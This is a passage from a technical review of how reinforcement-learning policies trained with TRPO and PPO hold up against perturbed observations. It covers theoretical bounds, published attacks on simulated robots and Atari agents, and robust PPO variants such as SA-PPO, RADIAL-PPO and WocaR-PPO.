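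The example assumes that increasing k keeps raising the reward. If the best value of k were 1, training would probably settle there after about 14 updates, and the same observation error would give a KL divergence of only 0.02. The sensitivity of the final policy therefore depends mainly on the task's reward, while the KL limit affects how quickly training reaches that policy.

An update limit does restrict how fast the sensitivity can grow, though only loosely. Let u be the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state. By the triangle inequality,

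TV(π′(· | s), π′(· | ŝ)) ≤ TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)) + 2u

A KL divergence of at most 0.01 in every state limits u to 0.071, so each update can add up to 0.14 to the distance. Eight updates could take it from 0 to its maximum of 1. TRPO does not guarantee even this per-update limit, because it limits only the average KL across states. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe TRPO's KL term as a regulariser in parameter space and their own as one in state space.

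### A tighter bound from the range of values

The straight-line bound allows for a mistake that turns the best possible future into the worst. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, replaced this assumption with a property of the policy, its *value function range*

W = maxₛ V(s) − minₛ V(s)

They start from an exact expression for the change in return:

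E[ Σₐ (π(a | ν(s)) − π(a | s)) · (R(s, a) + γV(s′)) ] / (1 − γ)

The average is over the states that the policy visits under attack and the next states s′ that follow. A perturbation that moves a share τ of the probability from some actions to others can change the expected next value by at most τW and the immediate reward by at most 2τR_max. The loss is therefore at most

τ(γW + 2R_max)/(1 − γ)

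At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the bound is τ(99W + 200). If every state has a value between 60 and 90, W is 30 and the multiplier on τ is 3,170, so the bound is informative up to a distance τ of about 0.06 instead of 0.01. If the robot recovers from any disturbance within a few steps, W might be 2, which would make the multiplier 398. A distance of 0.05 could then reduce the return by at most 20.

Ying and colleagues say that their bound is tighter than that of Zhang and colleagues. At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, it is tighter than the bound with the printed constant of 19,802 only if W, which can be at most 200, is below 198. It is never looser than the bound with the corrected constant of 20,000.

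They prove a similar bound for changed physics, where the loss is at most 2γW/(1 − γ) times the largest total variation distance between the original and changed transition probabilities. A policy with a small W therefore has better guarantees against both kinds of disturbance.

W includes the worst state anywhere, even one the policy never reaches. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a fallen posture has a value of 0. This makes W at least as large as the value of the best posture, so a policy that learns to hop better may have a weaker guarantee. The exact expression avoids this problem by averaging over the states visited under attack, but evaluating it requires knowing the worst adversary.

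Ying and colleagues found W too pessimistic and too difficult to estimate for training. They instead use the *conditional value at risk*, the average return over a chosen share of the worst episodes, and require a version of PPO to keep it above a threshold. They prove that this average cannot exceed the average value of the same share of worst starting states, so raising it also raises a lower bound on that value. This result does not bound W, because W covers all states, not only starting states, and Hopper always starts almost upright. The perturbation bound therefore motivates their algorithm but does not guarantee its robustness, and the evidence for the algorithm comes from their experiments with disturbed robots.

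### Certified lower bounds on the return

The previous bounds start from a distance between action probabilities at one step and multiply it to account for all later steps. Li, Panda and Xiang avoid this multiplication by comparing the probabilities of whole episodes. Their method certifies a *smoothed* policy, which adds Gaussian noise to each observation before choosing an action.

1. The noise has standard deviation σ. A perturbation moves the centre of the noisy reading, so the total variation distance between readings with and without it is at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. Here ε limits the sum of the absolute errors.
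2. They assume that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. After the first noisy reading, the attacked and unattacked episodes follow the same probabilities, so the distance between the distributions of whole episodes equals the distance between the first readings.
3. They minimise the expected result over all episode distributions within this distance. The set contains everything the adversary can do and much that it cannot, so the minimum is a valid lower bound.
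4. This is a convex problem with infinitely many unknowns, but its *dual*, an equivalent maximisation problem, has only two.
5. The program chooses the two numbers with a small sample of unattacked episodes, then estimates the bound with a larger sample. It subtracts a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the sampling error of an average, so that the certificate holds with 99 per cent confidence.

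Suppose the smoothed policy earns 1 in 95 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest. If σ and ε are both 0.2, the distance is at most 0.38. In the worst case, a probability of 0.38 moves from successful to failed episodes, so the certified average return is about 0.57. Estimating the average from 10,000 episodes would add a sampling margin of about 0.016.

For a budget on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, Li, Panda and Xiang use a different divergence, which gives a tighter limit. They also certify a risk-averse measure of the return G:

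(1/β) log E[exp(βG)], with β < 0

For small β this is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance. If G is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its mean is 0.5, but its risk-averse value at β = −0.6 is about 0.43.

The assumption that only the first observation changes is strong. Li, Panda and Xiang argue that an early error affects everything that follows. They also describe an earlier result by Kumar, Levine and Feizi, who converted deterministic adversaries into ones that use their entire budget at the first step. Even if this conversion covers later perturbations, there is a single budget for the whole episode, whereas the adversary in the MuJoCo tests may use the full box again at every step.

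The difference is large for Hopper. If each of the 11 observation entries can shift by up to ε = 0.075, the total Euclidean displacement over 1,000 steps can reach about 7.9. To keep the distance between whole episodes at 0.38, the smoothing noise would need a standard deviation of 7.9. Because the observations are normalised, this is almost eight times their typical variation, and the policy's input would be mostly noise.

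Li, Panda and Xiang tested networks that score a few possible actions, not PPO policies. They set the smoothing noise to 0.05 in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and to 0.2 in CartPole, and tested perturbation budgets from 0 to 1. In Lunar Lander, the total variation limit is 0.68 at a budget of 0.1 and 0.95 at 0.2, so it rules out almost nothing at larger budgets.

Their main finding is that risk-averse training generally raised the certified bounds, especially at large budgets. In Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The pattern was similar whether they certified the average return or the risk-averse measure with β = −0.2, −0.4 or −0.6.

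A machine replacement problem suggests why. A machine's wear rises from level 0 to level 9, and the policy decides when to repair it. A repair costs 5 at level 9 and 2 at any lower level. Risk-averse policies repair earlier, so a wrong reading of a worn machine is less likely to change their decision. But very cautious policies repair too often and lose return even without an adversary.

The printed sampling routine applies the exponential after every reward instead of once to the total, so it does not compute the measure in the theorem. The mistake may be only in the printed version, but anyone implementing the method from the paper would need to correct it.

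### Why there may be no best policy under attack

An ordinary finite MDP always has a policy that is best in every state at once. Zhang and colleagues show that this need not hold when an adversary controls the observations. Their counterexample has three states and two actions, *stay* and *move*. Moving leads from S₁ to S₂, from S₂ to S₃ and from S₃ back to S₁. The policy earns 1 for moving out of S₁ and 1 for staying in S₂ or S₃, and nothing otherwise. The adversary may show any of the three states, and γ is 0.99. (The transition list in their appendix contradicts the values they report, which match this description.)

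With true observations, the best policy moves in S₁ and stays in the other two states, so every state has a value of 100. The adversary can reduce all three values to 0 by showing S₂ when the true state is S₁, and S₁ when it is S₂ or S₃, so that the policy always takes the wrong action. The adversary can do the same to any deterministic policy whose action depends on the observation, because it can always show an observation that triggers the action that gives no reward.

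A policy that ignores its observations gives the adversary no influence. The table shows the values of such policies for different probabilities of staying.

| Probability of staying | Value of S₁ | Value of S₂ | Value of S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A policy that is best in every state would have to match the 100 in S₂ and S₃. The adversary can show it any state when it is in S₂ or S₃, so the policy would have to stay with certainty after every observation, which would make S₁ worth 0. A coin toss gives S₁ a value of 50, so no policy is best in all three states. Randomness can also help, because no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin toss in every state.

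Robust training can still have a sensible goal despite this result, because one can rank policies by their average return over the starting states. If the three starting states are equally likely, always staying earns an average of 66.7 and the coin toss earns 50. The ranking depends on how likely each starting state is, however, and always staying earns nothing if every episode starts in S₁. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether policies with memory could do better.

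Li and colleagues, in their work on the tension between optimality and robustness, assume that perturbations never change the optimal action. Under this assumption a best policy does exist, a result they credit to earlier papers from 2024 and 2025. The main idea is that an optimal deterministic policy takes the same action at s and at every permitted ŝ, so it loses nothing under attack. Any other policy under attack behaves like some policy with true observations, so it cannot earn more than the optimum. In the three-state example, this assumption would let the adversary swap only S₂ and S₃, and the ordinary optimal policy would keep its value of 100 everywhere.

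The assumption is plausible when a policy has few actions and the state is far from a point where the best action changes, but much less plausible for robots with continuous torques. If the ideal torque is 10 times the tilt, any error in the tilt changes the ideal torque, so the assumption holds only if the adversary cannot alter the tilt observation at all. Li and colleagues consider robustness and optimality compatible in most practical tasks, but their MuJoCo experiments use ordinary boxes, with ε up to 0.15. Some perturbations in those boxes almost certainly change the optimal torques, so the existence theorem does not cover these tests.

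Even when a best robust policy exists, training may not find it. Li and colleagues prove that gradient training against the strongest adversary approaches a *first-order stationary policy*, where the gradient of the return is zero, and ordinary policy gradients have the same limitation. Many policies can satisfy this condition, some of them fragile, and training on natural return alone does not favor the robust ones. Training against the adversary can have the opposite problem and end at a robust policy with a poor natural return. In an example Li and colleagues construct with two states and two actions, that policy's natural return, measured from the worst possible return, is less than half that of the policy from ordinary training.

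### How much observation error a policy can tolerate

An engineer who knows how much loss is acceptable can invert the perturbation bound to find how accurate the sensors must be, but the resulting requirement is extremely strict. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, limiting the loss to 10 requires a total variation distance of at most 0.0005, which allows the mean torque to move by about 0.001 standard deviations.

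*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* answers this question more precisely for partially observable problems with finitely many states and observations. The policy is a *finite-state controller*, which has a limited number of memory nodes, takes a fixed action at each node and moves to another node after each observation. The method finds the largest tolerance that keeps the loss of return acceptable when every observation probability may differ from its nominal value by up to that tolerance. Observations with zero probability in the nominal model must remain impossible.

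The paper considers both sticky and non-sticky errors. *Sticky* errors depend only on the state and action, as with a permanently faulty sensor. *Non-sticky* errors may also depend on the policy's earlier observations and actions. Every sticky error model is also allowed in the non-sticky case, so the tolerance for non-sticky errors can never be larger than the tolerance for sticky ones.

One of the examples is a rover that must decide whether to cross a sandy corridor or take a longer route. It can cross if the sand grains are large and smooth or small and angular, and otherwise it gets stuck. The rover measures grain size first and texture second. Suppose the grains are large and angular, so the rover can't cross. If it reads the size correctly but then misreads the texture, it enters the corridor and gets stuck. If it misreads both, the errors cancel and it takes the longer route.

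If each reading is wrong with probability 0.1, the rover gets stuck with probability 0.18. With a tolerance of 0.1, a sticky fault can raise both error rates to 0.2, which raises the probability of getting stuck to 0.32. A non-sticky fault can make the texture reading less accurate after a correct size reading and more accurate after a wrong one, which raises the probability to 0.36. If the highest acceptable risk is 0.32, the tolerance can be at most 0.1 for sticky faults and about 0.078 for non-sticky ones.

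The search is simple because a larger tolerance gives the adversary more choices, so the worst return can only stay the same or fall. The program first tests a tolerance of 0.5, then keeps the half of the interval from 0 to 1 that contains the answer and repeats. Ten halvings determine the answer to within 0.001. In each test, the program calculates the worst return for that tolerance from a Markov chain over pairs of one state and one memory node.

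For non-sticky errors, the paper proves that the adversary needs to know only the current memory node, not the full history, so the calculation takes polynomial time. For sticky errors, the same fault must apply at every node, so the choices depend on each other and the time can grow exponentially. Engineers can therefore use the non-sticky tolerance as an estimate that is faster to compute and more cautious.

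The program handled problems with tens of thousands of states, but the implementations approximate some of the value calculations, and the formal guarantees require exact ones. It does not cover Hopper's continuous observations or a neural network policy. Dividing each of the 11 entries in a Hopper observation into 10 intervals would produce 100 billion combinations.

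## What attacks do to trained TRPO and PPO policies

The return a trained policy loses depends heavily on the attack. When Li and colleagues tested plain PPO on Walker2d, random noise and two simple attacks each reduced its return by about 3 per cent or less. A stronger attack with the same perturbation budget reduced it by 93 per cent. Researchers have usually tested the strongest attacks on PPO, while the main tests of TRPO used simpler ones.

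### Early attacks on Atari policies

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested attacks on policies trained with TRPO, DQN and A3C to play four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). A3C is a policy gradient method that collects data from many copies of a game at once. All the policies had the same type of network, which received the last four frames at 84 × 84 pixels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. TRPO training ran for 2,000 updates, each with 100,000 steps of data and the usual KL limit of 0.01. Huang and colleagues trained five policies for each game and algorithm, attacked up to three of the best, and averaged each result over ten episodes.

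Their attack was the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which needs only one gradient calculation per frame. It treats the policy's most probable action as the correct one and calculates how each pixel affects a loss that grows as this action becomes less probable. It then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. DQN outputs action values instead of probabilities, so Huang and colleagues converted the values to probabilities for the attack, but DQN still played the highest-valued action.

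The experiments compared three limits on the perturbation. The input has n = 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 entries, and the figures below are for ε = 0.001.

- Each entry may change by at most ε.
- The Euclidean length of the perturbation may be at most √n·ε, or 0.168.
- The absolute changes may add up to at most nε, or about 28, which is enough to turn 28 entries from black to white.

Attacks under the limit on the sum did the most damage. This is unsurprising, because any perturbation that meets the limit on each entry also meets the limit on length, and any that meets the limit on length also meets the limit on the sum. In Pong, one attack under the limit on the sum drew a false ball below the real one.

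Even when the attack could change each entry by at most 0.001, it cut the return by at least half in many cases. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so converting the frame to that format would erase it. The result shows how sensitive the networks were to small changes, but an attacker who could only edit 8-bit image files could not have used this perturbation.

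TRPO and A3C policies also lost a lot of return, but they seemed more resistant than DQN policies, especially when the attack made small changes to every pixel on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. DQN may be more vulnerable because it always plays the action with the highest value, so a tiny change in two close values can switch its action completely. A similar change only slightly alters the probabilities from which TRPO and A3C draw their actions. This explanation is likelier than TRPO's KL limit, which A3C does not have. Some of the difference could also be due to chance, because there were at most three policies per game and algorithm.

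The attacker could harm a policy without access to its parameters. Perturbations calculated for one policy also harmed other policies for the same game, including those trained with a different algorithm, though they usually did less damage. Under the limit on the sum, perturbations calculated for a policy trained with a different algorithm did almost as much damage as a direct attack in most cases.

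Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, compared FGSM with random noise on an A3C policy for Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little harm and noise of up to 0.05 did a lot, while FGSM succeeded with far smaller changes. Attacking every tenth frame, about 125 frames per episode, had little effect, but attacking only when the policy's value estimate was high, about 120 frames per episode, was much more effective because the attacks disrupted the policy just as it was about to score.

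### What the standard attacks optimise

Tests on simulated robots commonly use six attacks, all of which keep the observation within the box of size ε around the true state. The simplest, random noise, uses no optimisation and adds an independent random error between −ε and ε to every entry at each step.

The *critic attack* follows the gradient of a value estimate to find an observation that lowers the estimate. Measuring the effect of a wrong action requires action values, but PPO's critic estimates only V, the value of a state. Minimising V(ŝ) finds an observation that looks like a bad posture, and the policy's response to that posture may do no harm in the true one. For instance, if the observation makes a robot appear to be tipping over, the robot might just take a more cautious step.

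The *maximal action difference* (MAD) attack maximises the KL divergence between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ) without using value estimates. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, this moves the mean torques as far as possible, measured in standard deviations. Like the perturbation bound, the attack does not account for whether the change in torque harms performance.

*Robust Sarsa* (RS) does take harm into account. The attacker first runs the fixed policy without perturbations and trains an action-value function Q(s, a) on the results, using a temporal-difference method called Sarsa. An extra penalty keeps Q from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, because sharp changes would give the attack misleading gradients. The attack then searches for the permitted observation ŝ that minimises

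Q(s, π(ŝ))

where π(ŝ) is the mean torque. The true state s stays in the formula, so Q estimates what the wrong torques do to the robot in its actual posture.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack that later work calls *SA-RL*. It trains a second neural network as the attacker. At each step this network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the box. The network's reward is the negative of the robot's reward. Zhang and colleagues trained it with PPO and treated the policy under attack as part of the environment. The attack therefore requires running the policy many times, but it does not require access to the policy's parameters or gradients.

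*PA-AD* also trains an attacking network, but its network outputs a direction in which to push the policy's action. A gradient step like FGSM then finds an observation that pushes the action that way. For Ant, the network outputs a direction in the space of 8 torques instead of a perturbation of 27 or 111 observation entries. The smaller output can make training easier, but the attacker needs the policy's gradients, and a single gradient step may miss the most harmful observation.

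### Why learned attackers do more damage

The action values in robust Sarsa describe a policy that receives true observations from the next step onwards, so the attack chooses each perturbation as if it were the last. SA-RL and PA-AD train on the total reward of episodes with an attack at every step, so they can learn to cause mistakes that reduce reward only at later steps.

For example, an attacker might be able to make a hopping robot take either a short hop or a long one. The short hop loses 1 point. The long hop loses nothing if the policy's observations are correct on landing, because the robot then leans back and recovers. The robust Sarsa values therefore treat the long hop as harmless, and the attack causes the short one. A learned attacker can cause the long hop and then hide the robot's tilt on landing, so that the robot falls and loses all its remaining reward.

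In the adversary's own MDP, robust Sarsa with exact action values makes one round of policy improvement, starting from an adversary that changes nothing. This round cannot raise the robot's value in any state, but it may leave that value far above the minimum. Training an attacker continues the improvement over many rounds. Because the training uses a neural network and limited data, it may miss the true worst case, and the attacker's strength depends on tuning.

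Some of the weaknesses that such attackers exploit do not come from neural networks. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best policy exactly for a small grid with a reward of 1 at the target and −1 at each trap. With true observations, the agent went straight to the target. An adversary that could only replace the agent's observed position with a neighbouring cell made it enter a trap repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues give the resulting reward as minus infinity, which is correct for the undiscounted total, but with their discount factor of 0.9 the discounted return could not fall below −10.

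On Ant, robust Sarsa lowered plain PPO's return from 5,687 to 268, and SA-RL lowered it to −872. On HalfCheetah, robust Sarsa lowered the return from 7,117 to 489, and SA-RL lowered it to −660. Robust Sarsa could make the robots stop, and SA-RL could make them run backwards.

### Plain PPO under six attacks

Li and colleagues trained 17 plain PPO agents for each task with identical settings and reported the median performance. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes.

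| Task | ε | Natural | Random | Critic | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 2,923 | 2,035 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,584 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | 4,463 | 3,281 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | 5,329 | 4,696 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

The worst result on every task came from a learned attack, either SA-RL (Hopper and HalfCheetah) or PA-AD (Walker2d and Ant). Testing with only one of them would have made plain PPO look safer than it was on two of the tasks. PA-AD's smaller output might explain its advantage on Ant, but it doesn't explain why PA-AD was stronger on Walker2d and SA-RL on HalfCheetah, since those two tasks have the same numbers of torques and observation entries.

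The lowest possible scores differ between tasks. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, and the robot earns a point for every step it stays up, so its return rarely goes far below zero. A return of 79 probably means that it fell within about a hundred steps. The standard deviation across episodes was only 2, so the attack seems to have caused much the same fall every time. On Walker2d, SA-RL's average of 719 had a standard deviation of 1,079, which suggests that the robot still walked a long way in a few episodes. Ant can lose points for as long as the episode lasts. If episodes ran for the usual 1,000 steps, a return of −3,107 is a loss of about 3 points per step.

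Random noise had almost no effect on Walker2d and Ant. The 52-point drop on Ant could easily be due to chance, since returns vary by about 1,000 points between episodes. On HalfCheetah, returns fell by 585 points, or 12 per cent. This is about five times the standard error of the difference, so the effect is almost certainly real.

Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects of random noise at the same budgets. Their plain PPO agents lost 34 per cent of their return on Hopper, 33 per cent on Walker2d, 23 per cent on HalfCheetah and 7 per cent on Ant. They trained 21 agents per method and reported the one with median robustness, so a single unlucky training run does not explain the gap. Random noise is therefore not harmless to plain PPO in general. The critic attack was no clear improvement on it: on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, random noise lowered the return slightly more. SA-RL, by contrast,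 did severe damage in both studies, removing between 76 and 126 per cent of the natural return on every task. (A loss above 100 per cent means that the return became negative.)

### Why average noise and worst-case noise differ so much

A test with random noise measures the average return over many perturbations, while a strong attack searches for the lowest return. If a few perturbations greatly reduce the return and the rest are harmless, the average barely changes.

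In the earlier linear model with equal weights on all n observation entries, if n is 17, only about one step in 9,000 has random noise that pushes the torque at least half as far in the harmful direction as the adversary does. That amounts to five or six steps in 50 episodes of 1,000 steps, and almost never two in a row. A walking robot can probably recover from one such push, but the adversary can repeat it at every step.

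The gap widens further over repeated steps because random errors partly cancel over time as well as between entries. After T steps, their sum has typically grown with √T, while the sum of the adversary's errors has grown with T. If the robot's posture reflects the sum of its torque errors over the last T steps, the adversary's effect is √(3nT) times as large as that of random noise. For 17 entries, the ratio rises from about 7 after one step to about 36 after 25 steps. Real robots correct some of these errors, so the exact numbers do not apply to MuJoCo.

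A good result with random noise is still useful if the real sensor errors are independent from one step to the next. It is less reassuring if the sensor has a constant bias, because those errors add up over time as an adversary's do, though nobody chose their direction.

### Attacks that break safety constraints

An attack can also do harm without lowering the reward. In *safe reinforcement learning*, the robot receives a *cost* as well as a reward, and training has to keep the average total cost below a threshold. PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO, subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight whenever the cost is too high.

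In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) attacked PPO-Lagrangian policies in two tasks. In the Run task, a robot earns reward for moving fast but incurs a cost if it crosses a side boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for running in a circle but has to stay inside a safe region smaller than the circle. Without attacks, the policies incurred almost no cost.

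Liu and colleagues designed two attacks, one that maximises the cost and one that maximises the reward. Both use learned action values, much as robust Sarsa does. The table shows the effect of the reward-maximising attack, averaged over five training runs with 50 episodes each.

| Robot and task | ε | Natural reward | Natural cost | Attacked reward | Attacked cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 0.05 | 561 | 0.2 | 625 | 184 |
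| Drone, Run | 0.025 | 346 | 0 | 359 | 79 |
| Ant, Run | 0.025 | 703 | 1.3 | 714 | 121 |
| Car, Circle | 0.05 | 447 | 1.3 | 296 | 89 |
| Drone, Circle | 0.025 | 707 | 4.6 | 122 | 20 |
| Ant, Circle | 0.025 | 187 | 4.5 | 232 | 81 |

The reward rose in four of the six cases, so an operator monitoring only the reward would have noticed nothing wrong in those cases. In the Circle task, however, the attack lowered the car's reward by 34 per cent and the drone's by 83 per cent.

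An attack that raises the reward of the best safe policy must also push its cost over the threshold. The best safe policy earns the most reward possible within that threshold, and a fixed policy under attack behaves like some other policy acting on true observations. If that other policy earns more, it must exceed the threshold. Trained policies are not exactly optimal, so a higher reward does not prove a violation, but in the experiments the two often occur together.

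The best safe policy also has no margin for error when riskier behaviour earns more reward. Suppose a cautious policy earns a reward of 100 at a cost of 5, a reckless one earns 150 at a cost of 45, and the cost threshold is 25. Choosing the reckless policy in half of the episodes raises the average reward to 125 and the average cost to exactly 25. Liu and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's average cost always equals the threshold in such cases, provided that the policy can mix behaviours, so any attack that raises its cost breaks the constraint.

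The attack that lowers the reward most may not be the most dangerous. MAD lowered the reward but often failed to raise the cost, probably because a robot that makes slow progress stays away from danger. For the car in the Circle task, it was less effective than random noise. Liu and colleagues also tried a version of MAD that perturbs the observation only when the predicted cost is high. For the drone in the Circle task, this version raised the cost to 29, more than either of their own attacks did.

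Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the cost under attack, but it has the same weakness as the perturbation bounds on the return. At γ = 0.99, it exceeds the largest possible cost once the total variation distance between the action distributions at the true and perturbed observations can reach about 0.0025. They call the bound tight because the extra cost it allows disappears as ε goes to zero, but this only shows that the bound is exact when there is no attack.

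### TRPO compared with PPO

Ying and colleagues tested TRPO and PPO under the same disturbances, along with *vanilla policy gradient* (VPG), which has neither a KL limit nor clipping, and two methods that control the risk of low returns. They trained ten policies with each algorithm on each of five MuJoCo tasks. Before any disturbance, PPO achieved higher returns than TRPO on all five tasks.

| Task | VPG | TRPO | PPO |
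|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 13 | 1,625 | 3,372 |
| HalfCheetah | 897 | 2,074 | 3,245 |
| Walker2d | 629 | 2,006 | 2,946 |
| Swimmer | 48 | 101 | 122 |
| Hopper | 888 | 2,391 | 2,726 |

Ying and colleagues then added Gaussian noise of increasing size to the observations. In a separate test, they applied an FGSM perturbation at every step. Larger disturbances generally lowered the return. VPG's return changed little, which Ying and colleagues attribute to its small value function range. A simpler explanation is that VPG's return was already low, especially on Ant, where it had learned almost nothing.

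The same problem affects any comparison between TRPO and PPO. If noise halved both returns on Ant, PPO would lose about 1,690 points and TRPO about 810, but PPO would still earn about twice as much. PPO would look less robust by points lost, equally robust by percentage lost, and better by remaining return. Ying and colleagues show the disturbed returns only as curves, and their conclusions concern their own method, so their experiment doesn't establish whether TRPO or PPO is more robust.

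Their attack on TRPO was also fairly weak because, like the one Huang and colleagues used, it takes a single gradient step and does not plan ahead. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used learned attackers, but only against PPO and its variants. None of these four studies tested SA-RL or PA-AD on a TRPO policy. On Walker2d, plain PPO kept 97 per cent of its return under MAD but only 7 per cent under PA-AD, so TRPO's results under simple attacks are weak evidence of how it would perform against a learned one.

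Theory also does not clearly predict which algorithm will produce the more robust policy, because neither algorithm's update limit controls the final policy's sensitivity to its observations. A difference could still arise indirectly, for example if one algorithm tends to produce policies with a wider distribution of torques or larger network weights.

A fair test would train both algorithms with the same network, observation scaling and amount of data, then apply the same learned attackers to policies with similar natural returns. Repeating the test with several values of the update limits δ and c would show whether the limits affect robustness. If they do, the attacked return should change with the limit even when the natural return stays the same.

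## Versions of PPO built to withstand perturbed observations

Researchers have modified PPO in two main ways to limit the damage from perturbed observations. Some methods change the objective so that the policy acts similarly, or at least keeps a high return, at observations near the true one. Others train the policy while an attacker perturbs its observations. Most of these methods lose far less return under attack than plain PPO, but some get a lower return with true observations, and it is unclear how much of that loss is necessary.

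### SA-PPO

According to the perturbation bound, a policy loses little return if its action probabilities hardly change between s and any permitted ŝ. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from PPO's objective. Their method, SA-PPO (for "state-adversarial"), penalises the largest KL divergence in each recorded state:

κ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of KL(π(· | s) ‖ π(· | ŝ))

If the toy controller's tilt reading can be wrong by 0.05, halving its factor from 10 to 5 reduces this divergence from 3.1 to 0.78. The weight κ sets the trade-off between reward and a smaller divergence. Zhang and colleagues tried six values of κ between 0.003 and 1. The penalty covers only recorded states, but the bound requires the maximum over all states, so SA-PPO loses the guarantee in much the same way as TRPO.

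Finding the worst ŝ is difficult because the KL divergence is at its minimum, 0, when ŝ = s. The gradient there is also 0, so an ordinary gradient search that starts from the true observation never moves. Zhang and colleagues use two alternatives:

- *Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD) adds random noise to each gradient step. It finds an actual observation in the box, but possibly not the worst one.
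- Convex relaxation calculates limits on the mean torques over the whole box. It never underestimates the largest divergence, and it takes only a constant factor longer than evaluating the network once.

The limits from convex relaxation can be loose. Suppose one unit outputs 2x, another outputs x, and the network subtracts the second from the first. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so does the result. The simplest relaxation treats the two units separately and gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8, three times as wide. The penalty then discourages changes in torque that no observation could cause.

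The table shows the natural return followed by the worst attacked return for each version.

| Task | Plain PPO | SA-PPO with SGLD | SA-PPO with relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

On Humanoid, SA-PPO with SGLD lost only 8 per cent of its return under attack, and its natural return was 26 per cent higher than plain PPO's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps training when observations have so many entries. They trained each method at least 15 times per task, so the improvement does not come from one lucky run. However, their tests predate the learned attackers SA-RL and PA-AD. When Li and colleagues attacked an SA-PPO policy on Walker2d, it kept a return of 2,775 under robust Sarsa but only 997 under PA-AD.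 SA-PPO's Humanoid return of 6,074 might also drop under a learned attacker.

The SGLD results may also come from a weaker search than the paper describes. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) report in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the original code makes the noise too small early in training, when the perturbation budget is still rising from zero, so the search barely leaves the true observation. Most later programs build on this code and have the same error. In their tests, one step of power iteration, a different search method, found larger divergences than ten steps of SGLD. SGLD still gave better returns under attack than relaxation on all three tasks, perhaps because relaxation's loose limits do more harm than an imperfect search.

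### RADIAL-PPO

SA-PPO penalises any change in the action probabilities, whether the new actions are better or worse. RADIAL-PPO, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes the advantage of each action into account. It first uses convex relaxation to find the range of mean torques that permitted perturbations could cause. If a recorded action has a positive advantage, it uses the mean in that range farthest from the action, which makes the action as improbable as possible. Otherwise, it uses the nearest mean.

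Dividing the resulting worst-case density by the old policy's density at the true observation gives a worst-case ratio w_wc, which replaces w in PPO's objective:

average over t of min( w_wc Â, clip(w_wc, 1 − c, 1 + c) · Â )

Suppose the toy controller's mean torque is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a perturbation can move the mean to anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. For a recorded torque of 0.7, the worst-case ratio is 0.54 if the advantage is positive and 1.45 if it is negative. In plain PPO, both ratios would be 1 at the start of an update. The minimum is the unclipped term in both cases, so the gradient immediately improves the policy's behaviour at the worst observation.

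For each sample, RADIAL-PPO's objective is no higher than plain PPO's clipped objective would be at any permitted observation. This makes it pessimistic about perturbations, unlike plain PPO's objective. However, it is not a lower bound on the return under attack, because the recorded states and advantages come from a policy that receives true observations. For example, if an attack would make a robot land in a posture it never reached during training, the objective does not account for the consequences.

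RADIAL-PPO trains on a mixture of this objective and the ordinary one. Andam and colleagues point out that the published code doesn't use the paper's formula. The code takes the smallest of six terms, which combine the ratios at the true observation and at both limits, each with and without clipping. Li and colleagues used the official code and measured a worst return under attack of 1,327 on HalfCheetah, while Andam and colleagues implemented the paper's formula and measured 4,028. The difference in formula may explain part of this gap, although the two studies also differed in tuning, attacks and software versions.

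### WocaR-PPO

WocaR-PPO, introduced by Liang and colleagues in 2022, tries to account for attacks at later steps as well. It trains an additional network, Q_wc, to estimate the return after an action if an attacker perturbs every later observation. The training target is

r + γ · min over â of Q_wc(s′, â)

where â ranges over the actions that a permitted perturbation of s′ could cause. Convex relaxation provides the range, and 50 gradient steps search it for the minimum.

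In the earlier hopping robot example, a long hop was harmless if the robot's observations on landing were correct, but caused a fall if an attacker hid the robot's tilt. RADIAL-PPO computes advantages as if the long hop were safe. An accurate Q_wc would give it a low value because the target includes the worst action after landing.

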